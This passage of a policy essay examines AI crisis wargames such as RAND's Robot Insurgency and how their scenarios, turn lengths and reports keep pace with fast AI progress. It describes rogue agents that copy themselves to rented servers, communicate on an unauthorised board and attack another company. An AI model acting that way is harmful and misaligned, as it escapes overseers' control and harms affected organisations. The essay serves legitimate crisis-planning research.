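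Commentators disagree about what such figures mean. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi thinks that progress is several months ahead of *AI 2027* and that AI systems may soon drive their own improvement. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* cites data on AI use inside OpenAI and Google. At OpenAI, the length of real tasks that AI could complete 80 per cent of the time grew far more slowly between June and October than METR's trend or *AI 2027* would predict.

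Both could be partly right, because benchmarks favour tasks that a computer can mark, and real work is messier. METR warned that the index in its Anthropic study might exaggerate real improvement for this reason. The right growth rate for a game probably depends on its scenario. Breaking into a server resembles a benchmark task, because the agent soon finds out whether it has succeeded. Replacing a finance department does not resemble one, so the 27-fold figure for the economic games is probably the most exaggerated in the table.

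### What an old scenario gets wrong

These multiples show how much one measure of AI capability has changed since the designers wrote down their assumptions. They don't measure the error in a game's conclusions, because some conclusions depend on those assumptions more than others. A government needs the phone number of a developer's duty officer whether agents can work alone for an hour or a week, but a plan that allows a week to identify the culprit may become useless if agents get faster.

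A scenario can become more realistic as it ages. The agents in Robot Insurgency took over factories around the world, which was far beyond what AI could do in spring 2025. As models improve, the scenario gets closer to reality, and the players' answers may become more useful than they were when RAND collected them.

Smith and colleagues told players to assume that little else had changed in the 12 to 18 months before the crisis, which is harder to defend. They chose such a near date because AI was improving so quickly, but if the horizon doubles every four months, it grows 8-fold to 23-fold in that time. Players would have to ignore this growth except where the script mentions it.

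The script mentions AI progress mainly on the attackers' side. Players face near-future AI agents with present-day defensive tools, though better AI would also help engineers find and repair weaknesses. This may be one reason many players thought an effective response to the rogue agent would be nearly impossible. A fairer briefing would also state what the defenders' AI can do.

"Today" also means something different to each group. A group that played in February 2026 started from a world where the horizon was about four times as long as it had been for a group in June 2025, even if both heard the same instruction. The instruction keeps each run up to date but makes the runs harder to pool. The political starting point also changes. Players in 2025 wished for a back channel to China, while players in late 2026 would begin with an agreement to create one.

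### A week between turns

A week passes between the two turns of Robot Insurgency. In that time, an agent that took one important step every ten minutes would take about 1,000 steps. July's entire attack on Hugging Face would also have fit within that week.

Long turns suit some decisions, since a cabinet committee may well need days to agree on a policy towards China. But they leave out the work of the people on duty between meetings. The committee can decide that somebody should isolate infected data centres, but no player has to choose which one in the middle of the night. Players in RAND's Societal Warfare games struggled to agree on a culprit and a response within a useful time, even though the game stopped to let them talk.

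The US Naval War College ran into a related problem in Global 21, the largest wargame in its history. Compton, Sampson and Mroszczyk's *Rethinking Wargame Design and Analysis in the Modern Age* describes the game from the organisers' perspective. The game ran 20 hours a day for nine days, with more than 700 participants. In the college's traditional games, players write orders, then experts work out the results during a pause, usually overnight, before the next turn begins. For Global 21, the organisers added Virtual Wizard, a set of computer simulations that helped determine which ships each side could find and track.

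The simulations didn't fit into the pause between turns. They took a long time to run, required human decisions along the way, and needed precise courses, speeds and positions, which senior commanders don't normally specify. Adjudication, which used to happen in that pause, began to look like a continuous simulation.

To solve this, the organisers appointed a few players from each side to a "Battle Watch". These officers followed the fighting minute by minute and made tactical decisions, but only within the orders their commanders had already given. Analysts then had to record which decisions came from the commanders and which from the watch.

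Global 21 had this trouble because of slow, demanding computer models rather than fast AI agents, but its solution could still work in an AI crisis game. A committee would write standing orders in the first turn, such as "isolate any data centre where two monitors report a copy of the agent". A duty team in another room would receive a new report every five minutes and act under those orders while the committee was away. If the team had to stop and ask permission on the third report, the organisers would have found a gap in the orders that a week-long jump would have hidden.

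Such a game could do without large simulations. Compton and colleagues think a computer model is worth its cost only when the research question depends on results that human adjudicators can't credibly produce. A model might be justified for estimating how fast an agent copies itself across a network, but not for deciding whether a chief executive tells the government about the copying.

### From a game to a change in policy

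CISA's playbook is the clearest documented case of an AI exercise informing a government plan. The agency published it about seven months after its first exercise with AI companies, during which the horizon would have grown a little over threefold. But CISA had already planned to write the playbook when the exercises began.

Influence is harder to establish for games that no agency commissioned for a particular plan. The timing doesn't show that Robot Insurgency contributed to the agreement to create a channel to Beijing, which came about a year and a half after the first games. Other people had proposed such channels, and the July attack gave both governments a more obvious reason to want one. Smith and colleagues list more games as their next steps and don't claim that Robot Insurgency had led any agency to change a plan. They were writing within months of the first run, when it would have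 been early to expect such a change.

A game may also influence policy before its report is published. The defence analyst Chris Dougherty, quoted in War on the Rocks, argues that insights from wargames don't shape policy just by existing. "Humans make the connection", and a game can create the network that brings an insight to someone who can use it. Proud Prophet fits this description, since the Defense Secretary took part through a stand-in and reportedly dropped several ideas afterwards. Similarly, an official who plays Robot Insurgency in the morning can ask for a list of developers' telephone numbers that afternoon, though the report published months later probably won't mention her request.

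This makes RAND's choice of current officials as players more valuable than the number of its reports suggests, but it also makes the effect hard to check. A year after each game, RAND could ask its players which of the requested playbooks now exist, who wrote them and whether the game contributed. Players would be answering from memory, but a dated plan could confirm some of their answers.

AI companies appear to be preparing for policy to move quickly. According to Ya Libnan's *AI companies plot “the day after”* (2026), which reposts an Axios report, executives think AI regulation has no chance of passing for now, but they want to shape the laws politicians will turn to after a first catastrophe. Their planning focuses mainly on educating members of Congress. Many industry insiders expected a major event within six to 12 months of October 2026.

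Those insiders are mostly unnamed and may be wrong. If they are right, a study that takes 16 months from first game to publication would come out after the laws it might have improved. A government without plans of its own would then choose among drafts from the companies it meant to regulate. This is a good reason to finish a few playbooks now, even imperfect ones.

### Keeping scenarios up to date

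Designers can keep a scenario current for longer by defining it by capability instead of by a date such as "early 2026". The crisis would begin when an agent can work unsupervised for a week, use stolen passwords and copy itself to rented servers. A reader who finds the report a year later can check whether current models have each capability. The definition has to be this specific because players can interpret a label such as AGI differently, as Predd and colleagues found in Two Moonshots.

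METR's trouble evaluating GPT-5.6 Sol limits this remedy. If evaluators can't tell how long a task a model can complete, nobody will know exactly when it passes a one-week threshold. Observed behaviour is a firmer starting point. For example, no benchmark is needed to establish that agents have exchanged messages on an unauthorised board.

Replaceable modules make a game easier to update. One sheet could describe the attackers' AI, another the defenders' tools, and a third the laws and diplomatic channels in force, while the crisis stays the same. In September 2026, the designers would have needed to change only the third sheet to include the US–China agreement. CSER reports that the developers of Intelligence Rising have simplified its model of technology and made other changes to keep the game focused and make it easier to evaluate. A simpler model should also be quicker to revise.

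But swapping a module can change more than the designer intends. In the AI-played game run by League and Dawson, an instruction to win had a larger effect than new nuclear weapons, and few designers would have predicted this from the length of the two edits. After each change, language models could play through the new script overnight to catch obvious faults before people play it.

Short interim reports would reduce the wait for findings. Girven's short newsletter article on the RAND games shows that the format is possible, though it gives only broad themes. A two-page note published six weeks after the last game could list what players decided, what the scenario assumed about AI, and which findings might change on review. The horizon would have grown by about 30 per cent by then, whereas it grew fourfold before RAND's loss-of-control study was published. The note would not have the peer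 review that a full RAND report gets, so it would be better suited to supporting a request for a contact list than a claim about how governments behave.

AI could speed up the analysis, but Global 21 suggests organisers should keep better records first. Its analysts fed data from the game into MAGE, an AI system developed by the Air Force Wargaming Institute, and compared its findings with their own. Compton and colleagues found that such tools could describe a wargame well but were unreliable at judging what mattered in it. This was partly because adjudicators used different names for the same ship, and the evidence for a single decision might be split between a slide, a spreadsheet and somebody's notes. Compton and colleagues recommend giving each unit one identifier and keeping a time-stamped record that links every decision to its reason and result, which would also help human analysts.

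The most direct remedy is to replay a scenario with updated facts, and RAND's light format makes this practical. Each run of RAND's game takes 27 player-hours. Even if the participants in Global 21 worked only eight hours a day, that game took about 50,000 person-hours, enough for more than 1,800 runs of RAND's. Large military games are hard to repeat. Appleget, Kline and Burks write that, because time and staff are short, each combatant commander's plan gets at most one wargame, which tests the commander's preferred option against the enemy's most likely one.

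A replay is hard to compare with the original game, whatever its script, because the players have changed too. Anyone who plays Robot Insurgency after July 2026 has probably heard about agents breaking into Hugging Face. To separate the effect of the updated facts from the effect of the news, organisers would have to randomly assign new players to the old or updated script in the same month.

Continuous play would bring a game closer to the speed of a real crisis, and armed forces are building the tools for it. Eurasia Review's *A Simulated War Must Never Become A Real Military Order* reports that Australia has opened a laboratory for extended virtual naval wargames and that NATO staff have used AI to help write exercise material. It also warns that invented reports could lose the labels marking them as fictional as they pass between connected systems. On 9 November 1979, a recorded missile-attack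 scenario spread by mistake beyond North American air defence headquarters, and aircraft took off in response. Checks exposed the error in less than six minutes.

The same could happen in a week-long drill at an AI company. If an AI assistant summarised a drill message about an escaped agent without mentioning the drill, an engineer might cut off real customers. Organisers would need to label every message as part of the drill, in a way that survives copying, and give players passwords that stop working when the drill ends. For most AI crisis games, an afternoon with a duty team would test the same delegation of authority with much less risk.

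### Do findings about authority and trust last longer?

Defenders of slow games can reply that the most important findings aren't technical. Ministers will still argue about who is in charge and whether to believe a company, even if AI models' abilities change every few months.

The games give this reply some support. The worry that governments depend too much on developers came up in Robot Insurgency in spring 2025. AI then improved considerably, but the same worry came up again in the European exercises that Shamir and colleagues published in July 2026 and in the economic games that RAND ran until May 2026. Some of this agreement may come from the format, since all these games used versions of the same method. The Hugging Face attack is better support because it was a real incident in which the victim depended on what OpenAI knew.

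But findings about institutions can also go out of date suddenly. A finding that developers have no duty to report a near miss may hold for years and then become false on the day a new law takes effect. Trust can change just as abruptly. The Societal Warfare players thought Chinese propaganda worked because Americans already distrusted AI companies. They had finished playing by April 2026, three months before OpenAI's agents attacked another company. A group that played in August might have given the public's distrust even more weight, or might have thought it was justified.

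Technical change can also overturn a conclusion about who should have the authority to order a shutdown. The question will probably remain relevant as models change, but the best answer depends on how much time there is to act. A cabinet committee can reasonably keep the decision for itself if a dangerous agent needs days to spread, but if the agent needs only minutes, the committee has to decide in advance which engineer may act without asking.
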